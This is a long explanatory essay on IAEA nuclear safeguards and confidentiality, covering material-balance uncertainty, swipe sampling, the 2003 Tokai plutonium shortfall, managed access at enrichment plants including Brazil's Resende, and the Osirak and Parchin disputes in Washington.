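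Today the Agency has radiation detectors and other sensors that run without an inspector present and, if the state agrees, can send their data directly to Vienna. Encryption prevents outsiders from reading the data, and authentication shows that the data came from the right instrument and that nobody has altered them.

These devices sometimes fail, and plant workers may have to break a seal in an emergency. Neither event shows that anyone has removed plutonium, but inspectors have to measure the material again to find out. In the process area of a large plant, that measurement would again have the 80 kg uncertainty. Where material is difficult to measure again, the Agency normally uses two safeguards at once, such as a seal and a camera, so that the material is still monitored if one fails.

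Greenpeace argued in 2002 that the safeguards planned for Rokkasho would miss diversions of tens of kilograms a year. This is plausible for the material balance alone, and perhaps even generous to the Agency. Whether it is true of the whole system depends on how reliably the devices would detect a removal that the balance missed. Outsiders have little evidence about this because the Agency's plan for each plant is an internal document. The Agency has good reason to keep the details secret, since a map of the cameras would show a thief how to avoid them.

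### Swipe samples under a code

Inspectors also look for traces of undeclared work. They wipe equipment and walls with ultraclean cloth from a kit assembled in a clean room. One person handles the cloth and another assists. Before entering, inspectors may swipe their own hands and clothing to check for particles from another plant. In cells too radioactive to enter, the operator takes the swipes with remote-controlled arms while an inspector directs the work.

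The Agency's laboratory screens each sample for radioactivity. The Agency can then send samples to qualified laboratories in its member states, under a code that does not reveal the plant or country. These laboratories can examine individual particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across and identify the isotopes in them. Anonymity protects the inspected state from curious foreign laboratories and makes it harder for a laboratory to slant its results for or against a particular country. The anonymity is probably imperfect, since an experienced analyst might recognise an unusual mixture of isotopes.

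Analysts wait until the results return to Vienna to compare them with the plant's declared activities and earlier samples from the same place. If the swipes contain a kind of plutonium that the declared fuel could not have produced, the Agency asks the state to explain it.

### What the Agency tells the state

The Agency evaluates the year's results together. Analysts compare the operator's measurements with the inspectors' and look for trends in the MUF, because a small loss every year is more suspicious than a small loss followed by a small gain. They also check the waste figures, because an operator could reduce the MUF as far as it liked by overstating the plutonium in its waste.

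If the Agency cannot explain a significant difference, it treats it as a possible anomaly. A group responsible for the country combines the plant's results with everything else the Agency knows about the state and recommends a conclusion. Committees within the safeguards department then review the group's findings. More than one person therefore checks the evidence, but they all work for the same department.

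The state receives two kinds of statement about the plant. The first reports what the inspectors did and found, and is preliminary because laboratory work may still be under way. The second gives the MUF for the whole period. Under paragraph 30 of the IAEA model agreement, the technical conclusion is this amount with its limits of accuracy. For the example plant, that would be 10 kg, plus or minus 160 kg if the Agency set the limits at two standard deviations.

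The public Safeguards Statement contains neither number. The 160 kg would be far more informative than the 10 kg, because it would show how heavily the conclusion depends on seals, cameras and other evidence. Keeping this margin secret doesn't help deter the state, the main target of safeguards, because the state already knows it. But an employee planning a theft might find the margin useful, and a competitor could use it to estimate the plant's output. Publishing the typical margin for each type of plant would avoid most of these risks, and the Agency already comes close to this with the percentages in its glossary.

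### Looking for plutonium that nobody declared

The checks described so far mainly test whether the state's declaration is correct. The Agency also has to check that the declaration is complete, because a state could keep accurate books for one plant and build another in secret. The sampling formula doesn't help with this, because nobody has a list of undeclared plants to sample at random. N is therefore unknown, and inspectors cannot calculate their chance of finding one.

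Analysts work out every technically plausible way the state could obtain enough material for a bomb. One route would be to divert spent fuel from a reactor, reprocess it secretly at a declared plant and turn the plutonium into metal at a hidden site. The analysts make no assumption about whether the government wants to do this. They identify each step and plan inspections that might reveal it.

Analysts compare the state's declarations under the Additional Protocol, which also cover its manufacture of certain equipment, with satellite images, scientific papers, patents, trade statistics and information from other governments. Inspectors checking the design of a declared reprocessing plant can also find equipment for processing fuel without declaring it.

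When one state reports sending nuclear material abroad, the Agency also looks for a matching receipt in the other state's reports. Every quarter it asks states about shipments that do not match, ignoring amounts below roughly 0.002 significant quantities (about 16 grams of plutonium). A government hiding an import would therefore usually need its supplier to hide the export too.

None of this produces a probability like the 90 per cent in the storeroom example. The broader conclusion means that the Agency has completed its evaluation of a state and found no indication of diversion or undeclared nuclear activity. It first drew this conclusion in 1999. The conclusion's value depends on how well the Agency looked, which outsiders find difficult to judge. But several independent kinds of evidence are harder to fake than one ledger, especially when some come from other countries.

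### The shortfall at Tokai

On 28 January 2003, Japan disclosed that the plutonium extracted at Tokai since 1977 was 206 kg less than expected (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). The plant had extracted about 6.9 tons in that time. A report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn opened with the claim that enough plutonium for 25 nuclear bombs was missing, but it also quoted an official who blamed mostly measurement problems and miscalculations.

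The 206 kg was not MUF. It was a shipper/receiver difference, the gap between what the sender of nuclear material declares and what the recipient measures. Japan's science ministry (2003), in *東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況*, explained that the senders had used computer codes to estimate how much plutonium their reactors had produced. Tokai had dissolved the fuel and measured the plutonium in an input tank. The differences had accumulated until September 2002. A working group from the government, the operator and the Agency then traced most of the gap:

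| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Washed from a filter into the liquid waste, bypassing the input tank | 106 kg |
| Decayed while the spent fuel was in storage | 29 kg |
| Stuck to discarded fuel cladding | 12 kg |
| Remaining difference | 59 kg |

The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported the same breakdown on 2 April, the day after the ministry's announcement. The remaining 59 kg was about 0.9 per cent of the plutonium processed, which the ministry considered reasonable given the errors in the measurements and reactor calculations. The Agency confirmed the revised figures.

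Still, 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities, and the Agency could not show by arithmetic alone that none of it had left the plant. Its confidence that nobody had diverted plutonium also depended on inspections, seals, surveillance and visits to look for undeclared activities.

The filter problem should not have been a complete surprise. Ehinger and Johnson write that the operator at Karlsruhe had filtered its samples before analysing them, so it missed the plutonium in undissolved fuel particles. The particles ended up in the waste there too. At both plants, the operator could have recorded every measurement accurately and still had the wrong total.

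At Tokai, the Agency's own sampling helped expose the error. Japan agreed in 1996 to let inspectors take random samples from the waste tanks. The Agency told Japan in 1998 that results from the samples differed from the operator's declarations, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The parties then studied the discrepancy and improved the operator's methods, but Japan did not announce the 206 kg shortfall until 2003. The ministry admitted the correction had taken too long.

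Earlier disclosure would have risked undue alarm. The 206 kg figure produced alarming headlines, and nine weeks later the unexplained amount had fallen by more than two thirds. That is a good reason to allow some time for checking, but hardly five years. Japan could have announced in 1998 that the two sides disagreed about how much plutonium was in the waste tanks, without revealing anything about how the plant worked.

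## Inspecting enrichment plants without revealing centrifuge designs

The Agency keeps most of what it learns at a reprocessing plant confidential. At a plant that enriches uranium with centrifuges, the operator also hides some of the equipment from the Agency's inspectors, who have to judge what the plant is doing without learning how the centrifuges work.

### Why the designs are dangerous

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb typically uses about 90 per cent. A gas centrifuge raises the proportion by spinning a gaseous uranium compound very fast in a tube. The heavier isotope, uranium-238, drifts towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators pipe many together into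 cascades, in which each stage passes its richer gas to the next.

Enriching uranium for reactor fuel takes most of the work needed to make bomb material. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. Enriching it to 4 per cent for reactor fuel removes 116 of those 140 atoms and leaves 24. Engineers measure this effort in separative work units (SWU). As a rule of thumb, turning natural uranium into one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235, takes about 5,000 SWU. Starting from 4 per cent material takes roughly a quarter as much.

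A thousand centrifuges that each deliver 5 SWU a year could make a significant quantity every year from natural uranium, in a building that might pass for an ordinary factory. The hard part is getting a design that works. In 2004 the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted that he had supplied enrichment technology and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea (Squassoni and Fite, *Brazil as Litmus Test*). Inspectors come from many countries and would remember any design details they saw.

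### What inspectors have to establish

The IAEA's guide for plant designers, *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, lists three kinds of cheating that inspectors must be able to detect. An operator could divert uranium from the declared flow, enrich undeclared uranium, or enrich uranium beyond the declared maximum.

Inspectors can do most of their checks for diversion outside the centrifuge halls. Uranium arrives and leaves in steel cylinders, which inspectors can weigh and sample. The Agency wants every shipment and receipt to be available for checking, and its inspectors verify at least 20 per cent of the flow, chosen at random. They draw up one balance for all uranium and another for uranium-235, because otherwise an operator could replace enriched uranium with the same weight of natural uranium without being noticed.

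These balances do not reveal uranium that was never recorded. If an operator connects an unrecorded cylinder to the cascade and takes the product away, the declared amounts still balance. Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) studied this problem for a planned American plant at Portsmouth in *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*. They concluded that entering the process building would help inspectors find hidden feed points, altered cascades and highly enriched uranium. They ranked the search for highly enriched uranium first, because nobody can make a bomb directly from reactor-grade uranium.

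Operators did not want to let inspectors into enrichment plants. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a collection of interviews, a former IAEA inspector recalls that operators at the Almelo plant in the Netherlands refused to let his team in. He says the team could work outside, but then could not give any assurance that uranium was not being diverted or enriched to higher levels.

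### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

According to Walker's *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017), such disagreements delayed a standard approach for more than a decade. In November 1980, six states with centrifuge technology set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the Agency and Euratom, the European nuclear authority, which has its own inspectors. The six were Australia, West Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States.

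West Germany and Japan disagreed with the United States about the purpose of safeguards, including whether inspections under the NPT should address undeclared material and activities. Some governments also suspected that the United States wanted to stop other countries from enriching uranium. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which ran a joint enrichment programme, struggled to form a common position. Walker found in government records that by late 1981 the British and Germans feared the Dutch would settle the terms for Almelo without them.

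One option was to send instruments into the halls instead of inspectors. In an American paper for the project, Gordon and colleagues considered 290 combinations of instruments, methods and objectives and reduced them to ten candidate strategies. In one method, plant workers would carry a sealed radiation detector through the hall while the inspector waited outside. The inspector would then need proof of where the detector had been and that the workers had used it properly at each point. Gordon and colleagues warned that this might not be practical. A similar question of proof arose decades later over samples from Parchin, an Iranian military site.

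Menzel (1984) reports in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* that after two and a half years the participants chose an approach they called limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls a limited number of times, at moments the operator cannot predict. Inside, they look for added valves, new withdrawal points and changes to the pipework. They also take radiation measurements and sometimes samples. In practice, the Agency came to give about two hours' notice of these inspections, which is enough time to fetch an escort but probably too little to rebuild a cascade.

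The limit on visits protects the designs but reduces the chance of catching a short violation. If inspectors make k visits on random days and the plant spends T days of the year making highly enriched uranium, the chance that at least one visit falls in that period is:

1 − (1 − T/365)^k

With six visits, inspectors would have a 40 per cent chance of arriving during a 30-day violation but only a 15 per cent chance during a 10-day one. Twelve visits would raise these figures to 64 and 28 per cent. Shorter violations have become a greater concern because the IAEA now recognises that some plants could turn low-enriched uranium into highly enriched uranium faster than it once assumed.

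Swipe samples show how highly uranium has been enriched without revealing anything about the centrifuges that enriched it. The IAEA has used them in centrifuge halls since 1996 to look for particles enriched beyond the declared level. These particles can remain after the operator has restored the original piping, so an inspection can detect undeclared enrichment weeks later.

### Who decides what is sensitive

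The Hexapartite approach covered only centrifuge plants. When Committee 24 drafted the Additional Protocol, it needed a rule for the other places inspectors could enter. The Secretariat's first draft had no article on managed access. The second draft let a state arrange restrictions for safety or to protect commercial information, as long as inspectors could still establish that the place held no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

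Rosenthal and colleagues show that in July 1996 Germany asked the committee to extend protection to information that could help nuclear weapons spread. Germany cited an agreement from the late 1950s by which the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Germany kept centrifuge technology classified, and called it one of the most effective non-proliferation measures ever. It also wanted to make managed access compulsory, which would have stopped a state from showing inspectors sensitive technology even if it was willing to. The Secretariat replied that it could not insist on managed access.

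Germany then proposed in writing that states should be able to protect "classified" information. In October the Netherlands, which had centrifuge secrets of its own, objected that a state could label whatever it wanted as classified. The United States also warned against making everything subject to managed access. Germany offered to reconsider if the article covered security, and the chairman concluded that the committee should avoid the word "classified". The next draft still referred to national security, but Australia, which had earlier supported the idea, now thought the phrase too open to interpretation.

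The final Article 7 allows managed access on a short list of grounds:

- preventing the spread of proliferation-sensitive information;
- meeting safety or physical protection requirements;
- protecting proprietary or commercially sensitive information.

The committee also had to decide what inspectors could still insist on. Brazil wanted to let them resolve inconsistencies but not look more generally for undeclared activities. Germany doubted that anyone could establish that something was absent. The Secretariat answered that inspectors could do so at a specific location, but not for a whole country. The committee kept the wider purpose but softened the standard. Under Article 7, restrictions must not prevent the Agency from doing what is necessary to provide "credible assurance" that the location has no undeclared material or activities.

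Greece proposed adding that the Agency would decide what was necessary. The chairman thought this was redundant because everyone already understood it that way. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that a state decides whether, for example, a particular item is commercially sensitive, while the Agency decides which activities it needs to carry out. Omitting Greece's wording was probably a mistake, because a government in a dispute will rely on the treaty's text and the other side will have to cite the minutes of a 1997 meeting.

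Under the article, a state may tell the Agency in advance where it expects to need managed access, but it does not have to. Inspectors already on a site can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Nothing in the negotiating record explains how the two sides should agree on covers and viewing routes in that time.

### The covered centrifuges at Resende

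Brazil had the same worry about time at Resende, where a state company was preparing to open an enrichment plant with centrifuges designed by the navy. Squassoni and Fite write that Brazil reportedly feared two hours would not be enough to shield its machines from foreign inspectors. When inspectors came in April 2004, Brazil barred them from seeing many of the centrifuge components, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection*.

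Brazil's stated reason was commercial. Its science minister, Eduardo Campos, said that an electromagnetic device made Brazilian centrifuges 30 per cent more efficient, as MercoPress reported in *Nuclear plant inspectors in Brazil* (2004). The device was apparently a second magnetic bearing, where other designs used one. Some critics doubted its value because Urenco, the British-Dutch-German enrichment company, had reportedly tried the idea and dropped it as inefficient. Brazil was also rumoured to be hiding a design it had secretly obtained from Urenco or Pakistan.

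The foreign ministry said that nobody had ever questioned Brazil's compliance with its nuclear treaties, according to Agência Brasil's *Foreign Ministry releases note uranium plant and refutes comparison rogue states* (2004). But Milhollin and Palmer pointed out in *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (2004) that the outcome would also set a precedent for Iran. If the Agency accepted a cover because it trusted Brazil, it would have to explain to less trusted states why they could not have one.

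On 18 October 2004, IAEA experts accepted Brazil's restrictions for a trial visit, and the next day they went to Resende to find out whether the restrictions would impede their work, Dawn reported in *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004). Brazil let them see pipes and valves but not other centrifuge components, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). They returned on 16 November to confirm what Brazil had told them about the next steps before enrichment could begin. The two sides had a deal by late November, MercoPress reported in *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection* (2004).

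The best available account of the terms comes from Squassoni and Fite, who relied on the trade press and qualified their account with "apparently". Brazil could cover the bearings in the plant's first module, which would contain four cascades, but had to redesign the casings for later modules. The Agency would use additional seals, cameras or similar measures where uranium entered and left the cascades. A Brazilian official played down the affair, telling the US embassy that the October visit had dealt mainly with mundane technical matters, according to a cable that Scoop published as *Brazil and the IAEA*.

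Article 7 did not govern this agreement because Brazil had no Additional Protocol, and it still had none in March 2009, according to Rosenthal and colleagues. Yet the two sides divided the decision in much the same way. Brazil chose what to hide, and the Agency tested whether it could work with what remained visible. Brazil began testing the plant with uranium in February 2005. Morrison's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present* gives 6 May 2006 as the date of its inauguration. Inspectors still visit the plant, and in December 2025 six from the Agency and six from ABACC, the joint Brazilian-Argentine inspectorate, took a course on inspecting Brazil's enrichment plants, partly at Resende.

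### When a restricted view is enough

Whether a cover matters depends on the question inspectors are trying to answer.

| Question | Useful evidence | Effect of hiding the centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Is declared uranium missing? | Weights and samples from cylinders | Very little |
| Has the plant enriched undeclared uranium? | Feed and withdrawal points, pipework, plant capacity | Small if the pipes stay visible, though capacity is uncertain |
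| Has enrichment exceeded the declared level? | Swipes, gas samples and measurements on pipes | Small if inspectors can trace the pipes |
| Where did the design come from? | The machines themselves | Serious |

Inspectors need to see an enrichment plant's pipes, but not the bearings that hold the centrifuge rotors in place, because the bearings don't show where the gas goes. An enrichment measurement taken through a pipe wall applies only to the gas in that pipe, so the IAEA guide requires inspectors to be able to trace the pipe back to the cascade. Covering each bearing doesn't interfere with this check, but a curtain in front of a whole row of machines could hide a second pipe.

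The guide suggests fixed inspection routes from which inspectors can see the pipework but not the sensitive parts of the machines. It allows curtains and covers only where restricting access would not adequately protect the secret. Where pipes run through closed spaces, designers can install access panels with sensors that alert the Agency if somebody opens them. Similar sensors on centrifuge covers could show that nobody had altered what was behind them between visits.

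Capacity is a harder problem. Squassoni and Fite cite critics of the Hexapartite approach who complain that the Agency does not check how much each centrifuge can enrich. An operator could understate that capacity and use the surplus to enrich undeclared uranium. A plant that declared 100,000 SWU a year but could deliver 110,000 would have enough spare capacity to produce two significant quantities of highly enriched uranium.

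Brazil's claim about its bearing shows how this might happen. If the 30 per cent advantage was in output rather than electricity use, an inspector who assumed ordinary centrifuges would underestimate the plant's capacity by almost a quarter. The plant could use that spare capacity only by processing more uranium, so the extra monitoring at Resende's feed and withdrawal points was a good answer to the uncertainty the covers created, provided that inspectors could be sure there were no other such points.

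No arrangement of this kind would have settled the rumours about Urenco or Pakistan. An investigator tracing a smuggling network would need to compare the machines, including the parts that Brazil most wanted to hide. Inspectors checking that a plant makes only declared reactor fuel do not need to establish where the design came from, but they should not let anyone cite their conclusion as evidence that the design was home-grown.

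If a state refuses to uncover something the Agency says it must see, Article 7 favours the Agency, but the state still controls access. The Agency can only withhold its conclusion and take the matter to the Board. It had an unusually good bargaining position at Resende because Brazil was eager to start the plant. A state whose centrifuges are already running has much less reason to compromise.

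## Two disputes in Washington over evidence outsiders could not see

At Resende, the Agency's experts could visit the plant and check whether Brazil's covers interfered with their inspections. Members of the US Congress could not make a similar check when they had to judge safeguards at a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and at a military site in Iran in 2015. Both times the Agency assured them that its procedures were sound, but its confidentiality rules limited what it could show them.

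### Richter's argument about Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak (Iraq's name for it was Tamuz-1), a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Israel said Iraq meant to use it to make material for nuclear weapons. Iraq replied that it was a party to the NPT and that inspectors had accounted for all its enriched uranium.

Roger Richter, an American inspector in the Agency section responsible for Iraq, resigned on 16 June and testified in Washington three days later. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing record, *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981), contains his full argument. He accepted that inspectors could keep track of the reactor's fuel, but was concerned that Iraq could use the reactor to turn other uranium into plutonium.

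Iraq had bought about 100 tons of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate that inspectors did not have to account for. Richter thought Iraq could convert it into uranium metal or oxide and place pieces in or around the reactor core, where neutrons would turn some of the uranium into plutonium. Iraq could then extract the plutonium in laboratories supplied by Italy. Inspectors had no right to enter these laboratories unless Iraq declared nuclear material there.

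Richter estimated that the reactor could make 17 to 24 kg of plutonium a year. He said inspectors would come only three times a year, after weeks of notice, and that Iraq could remove the hidden uranium from the reactor within days. At 24 kg a year, the reactor could make 8 kg, one significant quantity, between visits.

The Agency had no cameras at the reactor. Richter thought they would help only up to a point. Scientists constantly move samples in and out of a research reactor, and a camera cannot distinguish a hospital isotope from a piece of uranium containing plutonium.

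Richter had never been to Iraq. Since 1976 only Soviet and Hungarian inspectors had gone there, because Iraq could refuse inspectors from other countries. He knew the reactor from the Agency's files. The senators could not read those files, so they had difficulty telling which of his claims came from them and which he had inferred.

Herbert Kouts, a nuclear specialist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, gave the committee a more favourable view. He agreed that the Agency's accounting would miss plutonium made from undeclared uranium, but he expected people at the site to notice the work. The added uranium might generate a tenth as much heat as the core and need its own cooling, and workers would have to move it in heavy shielded containers. French technicians were due to stay until 1989 and would probably see some of this. Richter replied that Iraq could keep them out of the Italian laboratories.

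The witnesses also disagreed about what Iraq's choice of reactor revealed. Kouts said he would not choose Osirak for a secret programme, because it needed a steady supply of enriched uranium from abroad. Richter said Iraq had first asked France for a graphite reactor, which makes plutonium more easily, and France had refused. Both thought Osirak was too big for Iraq's research needs, but Kouts compared it to the unprofitable national airlines that many countries own.

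### The Agency's reply

Gruemm, the Agency's head of safeguards, answered later that year in *Safeguards and Tamuz*, which considered two ways Iraq might have cheated. One was to take the highly enriched uranium out of the reactor's fuel. But France had delivered only about 12 kg, less than half a significant quantity, so the Agency had inspected only two or three times a year. It planned to inspect every two weeks once more than a significant quantity of fresh fuel was on site.

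The other way, Richter's, was to make plutonium in the reactor. Gruemm estimated that the reactor could produce at most one or two significant quantities a year, or 8 to 16 kg of plutonium. To reach that maximum, Iraq would have had to put 15 to 20 uranium elements among the fuel and surround the core with more. Inspectors looking into the pool would have seen them, and the Agency planned to install automatic cameras to record between visits. Iraq would also have used up several cores of fuel a year, and all of that fuel had to come from France.

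The planned inspections greatly change Richter's calculation. At 24 kg a year, a reactor makes about 0.9 kg in two weeks. To collect 8 kg, Iraq would have had to load and empty the reactor about nine times without anyone noticing. By Gruemm's figures, it would have taken 13 to 26 rounds. Repeating the process that often is much less plausible than a single four-month run, even if an operator could clear the reactor in a few days.

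But the Agency had not yet begun these inspections. John Boright of the State Department told the senators that the Agency and Iraq were still discussing the detailed arrangements for an operating reactor. Gruemm wrote that Iraq had indicated it would accept any approach that did not discriminate against it. Richter had described the inspections as they stood and doubted that they would improve much, while the Agency was defending inspections it expected to carry out later.

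The US administration also sent the committee a rebuttal, which it had checked with the Agency. It corrected Richter on an important point. The agreement with Iraq allowed up to 50 person-days of inspection a year at each French reactor, including some unannounced visits, so the three visits a year were the Agency's practice, not a legal limit. The administration's answer about the Italian laboratories was weaker. It said Iraq would have violated the NPT if it had put nuclear material in them without telling the Agency. That was true, but Richter was worried about a government willing to violate the treaty.

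Some of the hidden evidence came out the day before Richter testified, when Senator Alan Cranston announced that American sources inside the Agency had given him four of its internal documents. According to Cranston, nine senior specialists had agreed that ways of secretly making plutonium were "technically practicable", and thought it very unlikely that some states would accept the inspections needed to detect them. He gave the documents to reporters and said they were not classified, according to JTA's *Cranston Presents IAEA Documents Showing Iraq Could Have Produced up to Three*.

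The documents did not settle the argument. Richter took them as evidence that the Agency was resisting better inspections of large research reactors, while the administration took them as evidence that the Agency was dealing with the problem. Both readings are reasonable, since specialists who list a system's weaknesses may be about to fix them or complaining that nobody will.

A smaller disagreement, about an inspection in January 1981, was easier to resolve. Cranston had heard that the inspectors worked by flashlight and could not check several fuel elements because nobody could find the key to a vault. Gruemm wrote that they had needed flashlights only in rooms without wartime blackout and had satisfactorily accounted for the fuel stored under water, but he did not mention a key. The inspectors' report would presumably have shown who was right. In November, after the bombing, two inspectors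 counted all 39 fuel assemblies, so Iraq had not taken the fuel.

### Did Richter break his duty?

In 1980, while he was still an inspector, Richter had sent the US mission in Vienna a written analysis of the Iraqi programme. When he started to read an extract to the committee, Senator John Glenn stopped him to ask whether it was classified. A State Department official in the room had apparently said it was secret. The chairman, Charles Percy, then read aloud Article VII.F of the Agency's Statute, the secrecy rule for staff, and asked Richter not to read the extract. Richter paraphrased it instead.

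This protected very little, because Cranston had read out most of the passage the day before, reporters already had it, and the committee printed it in full in the hearing record. The senators also kept confusing whether the US government had classified the document, which was a matter of American law, with whether Richter owed the Agency his silence. The second question depended on the Agency's Statute, regardless of how the State Department had marked the document.

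He probably broke his duty to the Agency. His opinion that Iraq wanted a bomb was his own, but he also described the design information Iraq had submitted, the timing of inspections and the lack of cameras, which he knew about because of his job. Article VII.F has no exception for an inspector who believes that safeguards are failing. Its wording is less clear on whether it still covered him after he resigned, though the Agency's present staff regulations extend the duty to former employees. The analysis he gave to a government in 1980 is harder to defend on that ground, because he was still on the staff.

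Cranston called the testimony an act of conscience. Glenn welcomed it but objected to the principle, because anyone with a secret and a grievance could make the same claim. Glenn had a point, since a mistaken inspector can do as much damage as a correct one. But the testimony also gave the public a better account of the Agency's methods. Gruemm said he could go beyond the usual confidentiality rules because so many details of the reactor were already public. He still could not print the Agency's own information on its layout, so he used diagrams of Osiris, a similar reactor in France.

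An independent reviewer with access to the files could have checked most of Richter's allegations, including those about the inspection rights, the January visit and the state of the talks with Iraq. The reviewer could have told the senators which statements were accurate without publishing the reactor's plans. The senators would still have had to decide how much to trust Iraq.

### The export regulator's complaint

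The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted the evidence for a more practical reason. It licensed American exports of nuclear fuel and equipment, and the law required it to find that Agency safeguards would apply to them. In November 1981 the Commission told Congress it was concerned that the system would not detect diversion at some types of plant, and that member states would not hear of a diversion in time.

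Its chairman, Nunzio Palladino, explained in a second letter the following March that the commission rarely had much specific information from the Agency about safeguards in the country or at the plant receiving an export, because of confidentiality rules and international sensitivities (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1982). It did receive plenty of general information, including some about how safeguards worked at certain types of plant. A regulator might learn from this that a particular kind of reactor was hard to inspect, but not whether inspectors had managed to inspect the reactor whose owner was asking for fuel.

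The Commission decided to ask other parts of the US government for more frequent briefings and to examine the worrying cases more closely. It read the law as requiring it to establish that safeguards would apply, and judged the wider risk of an export separately. Commissioner Peter Bradford disagreed, arguing that the Commission could not find that safeguards "applied" if it knew they were likely to be ineffective. On his reading, the Commission had to refuse exports to heavy-water reactors that refuel while running, and only the president could approve them.

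Bradford's reading fits the law's purpose better, but it would have been hard to apply fairly. Without inspection results, the Commission would have had to treat every reactor of that type alike, including well-inspected ones in countries that nobody suspected. Briefings from other US officials could supply intelligence about a buyer's intentions, but they made the regulator dependent on a government that might want the sale to go ahead.

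Congress heard the complaint too. Senator Gary Hart had chaired the subcommittee on nuclear regulation, yet he told a House hearing in March 1982 that he had only recently learned of the weaknesses, from the Commission's November letter and a former inspector's testimony. Kamerer (1982) reported to the commissioners in *House Foreign Affairs Hearing on IAEA Safeguards* that Hart wanted more disclosure because Hart thought a better-informed public would insist on stronger safeguards or tighter export controls. Clement Zablocki, who chaired the House committee, warned that the Agency's inspectors might receive less information if it became too open.

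Zablocki's warning applies more to plant drawings than to inspection statistics. A state might well withhold drawings if it expected them to reach a foreign legislature, but it would have less reason to do so if the Agency published how often it met its own inspection targets at each type of plant. Ruby (1981) reports in *Diversion of nuclear fuel for arms may go undetected, U.S. admits* that Victor Gilinsky, another commissioner, had already urged the Agency to publish more of its findings.

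Even Americans living near an inspected plant had to rely on its owner for the results. In December 1981, Agency inspectors visited an Exxon fuel factory in Richland, Washington, to check its stock of more than 200,000 kg of uranium. The Agency published no finding about the plant, and Wolf (1982), in *Diversions and Alarms*, could report only that two Exxon employees said the inspectors' measurements closely matched the company's own.

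### What Iraq was hiding

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers in Iraq. The inspectors found a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Iraq had built much of the programme after the bombing of Osirak, and had failed to declare all its nuclear material and facilities (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1997).

The inspectors also learned that Iraq had tried something close to the method Richter described. It had secretly irradiated undeclared uranium in a smaller, Soviet-supplied reactor that the Agency inspected, and had separated a few grams of plutonium. This was less than a thousandth of the 8 kg that counts as a significant quantity, and far easier to hide. The episode confirms that Iraq was willing to deceive inspectors and that the method could work on a small scale, but not that the Agency would have missed large-scale production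 at Osirak.

Publishing the whole Osirak file in 1981 would therefore have answered some of the Senate's questions but not the main one. Senators could have learned how many inspections the agreement allowed, what happened in January and whether Iraq had accepted cameras. They would not have learned of the enrichment programme, because the file contained only what Iraq had declared and what inspectors had seen. If the file showed no violations, it might even have reassured them too much.

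Better evidence about the inspections would not necessarily have changed Israel's mind. Gruemm quoted the Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman as saying that safeguards were good while a state respected them, but that the state could leave the NPT with three months' notice. The State Department also told the committee that Israel had presumably doubted the world's response to an Iraqi bomb programme more than the inspectors' ability to detect one, and better evidence could not have settled that doubt.

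### A confidential arrangement for Parchin

The 2015 dispute was about how the Agency would collect evidence at Parchin, a military complex south-east of Tehran, before it had any results. In 2011 the Agency had reported information that Iran had installed a large steel chamber in a building there for explosives experiments that could help develop a nuclear weapon. Iran denied it. Early in 2012 the Agency asked to visit the building, but Iran refused for more than three years. Meanwhile, satellite images showed workers demolishing structures and moving earth around it.

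On 14 July 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The same day, Yukiya Amano, the Agency's Director General, signed a "road-map" with Iran for resolving the questions about its past weapons research by the end of the year. The road-map was public, but it referred to a separate, confidential arrangement for Parchin.

Two Republican members of Congress, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Mike Pompeo, learned on a visit to the Agency in Vienna that it would not show them the arrangement. They objected that Congress was about to vote on the nuclear deal and that a law passed in May required the president to submit any side agreements along with the deal. The Obama administration replied that it could not submit a document it did not have. The arrangement was between Iran and the Agency, though US officials had received briefings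 on it.

Amano met members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in private on 5 August. He told them that he had a legal obligation to keep the arrangement confidential, and that the Agency had similar obligations to other countries. If he had made an exception for the US Senate, he could hardly have refused the parliament of any other member state. The committee's chairman, Bob Corker, said afterwards that most members had left more worried about the inspections than when they arrived.

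### The leaked draft

Two weeks later the Associated Press reported that Iran would use its own inspectors at Parchin, and then published the text of what it described as a draft of the arrangement. An unnamed official had told the agency that the final version was not substantially different.

Under the draft, Iran would give the Agency photographs and videos of agreed locations, taking military concerns into account. It would also provide seven environmental samples from inside the suspect building and two from outside the complex. The work would use Iranian equipment that met the Agency's specifications, and the Agency's containers and seals. The Agency would ensure the "technical authenticity" of the work. Amano would visit afterwards as a guest of the government.

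Critics concluded that Iran was inspecting itself. The draft repeatedly stated that Iran would provide the evidence and never mentioned an inspector in the room. A swipe sample is useful only if it comes from the right place. An Iranian technician could wipe a freshly painted wall instead of a dusty corner, or bring a clean cloth from another building, and the laboratory would analyse the sample just as accurately.

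Some supporters of the deal doubted that the document was genuine, partly because it called the country the "Islamic State of Iran" instead of the Islamic Republic. Amano could not settle this new question by publishing the signed text. On 20 August he said it was a misrepresentation to suggest the Agency had handed responsibility for inspections to Iran. He called the arrangement technically sound and consistent with long-established practice.

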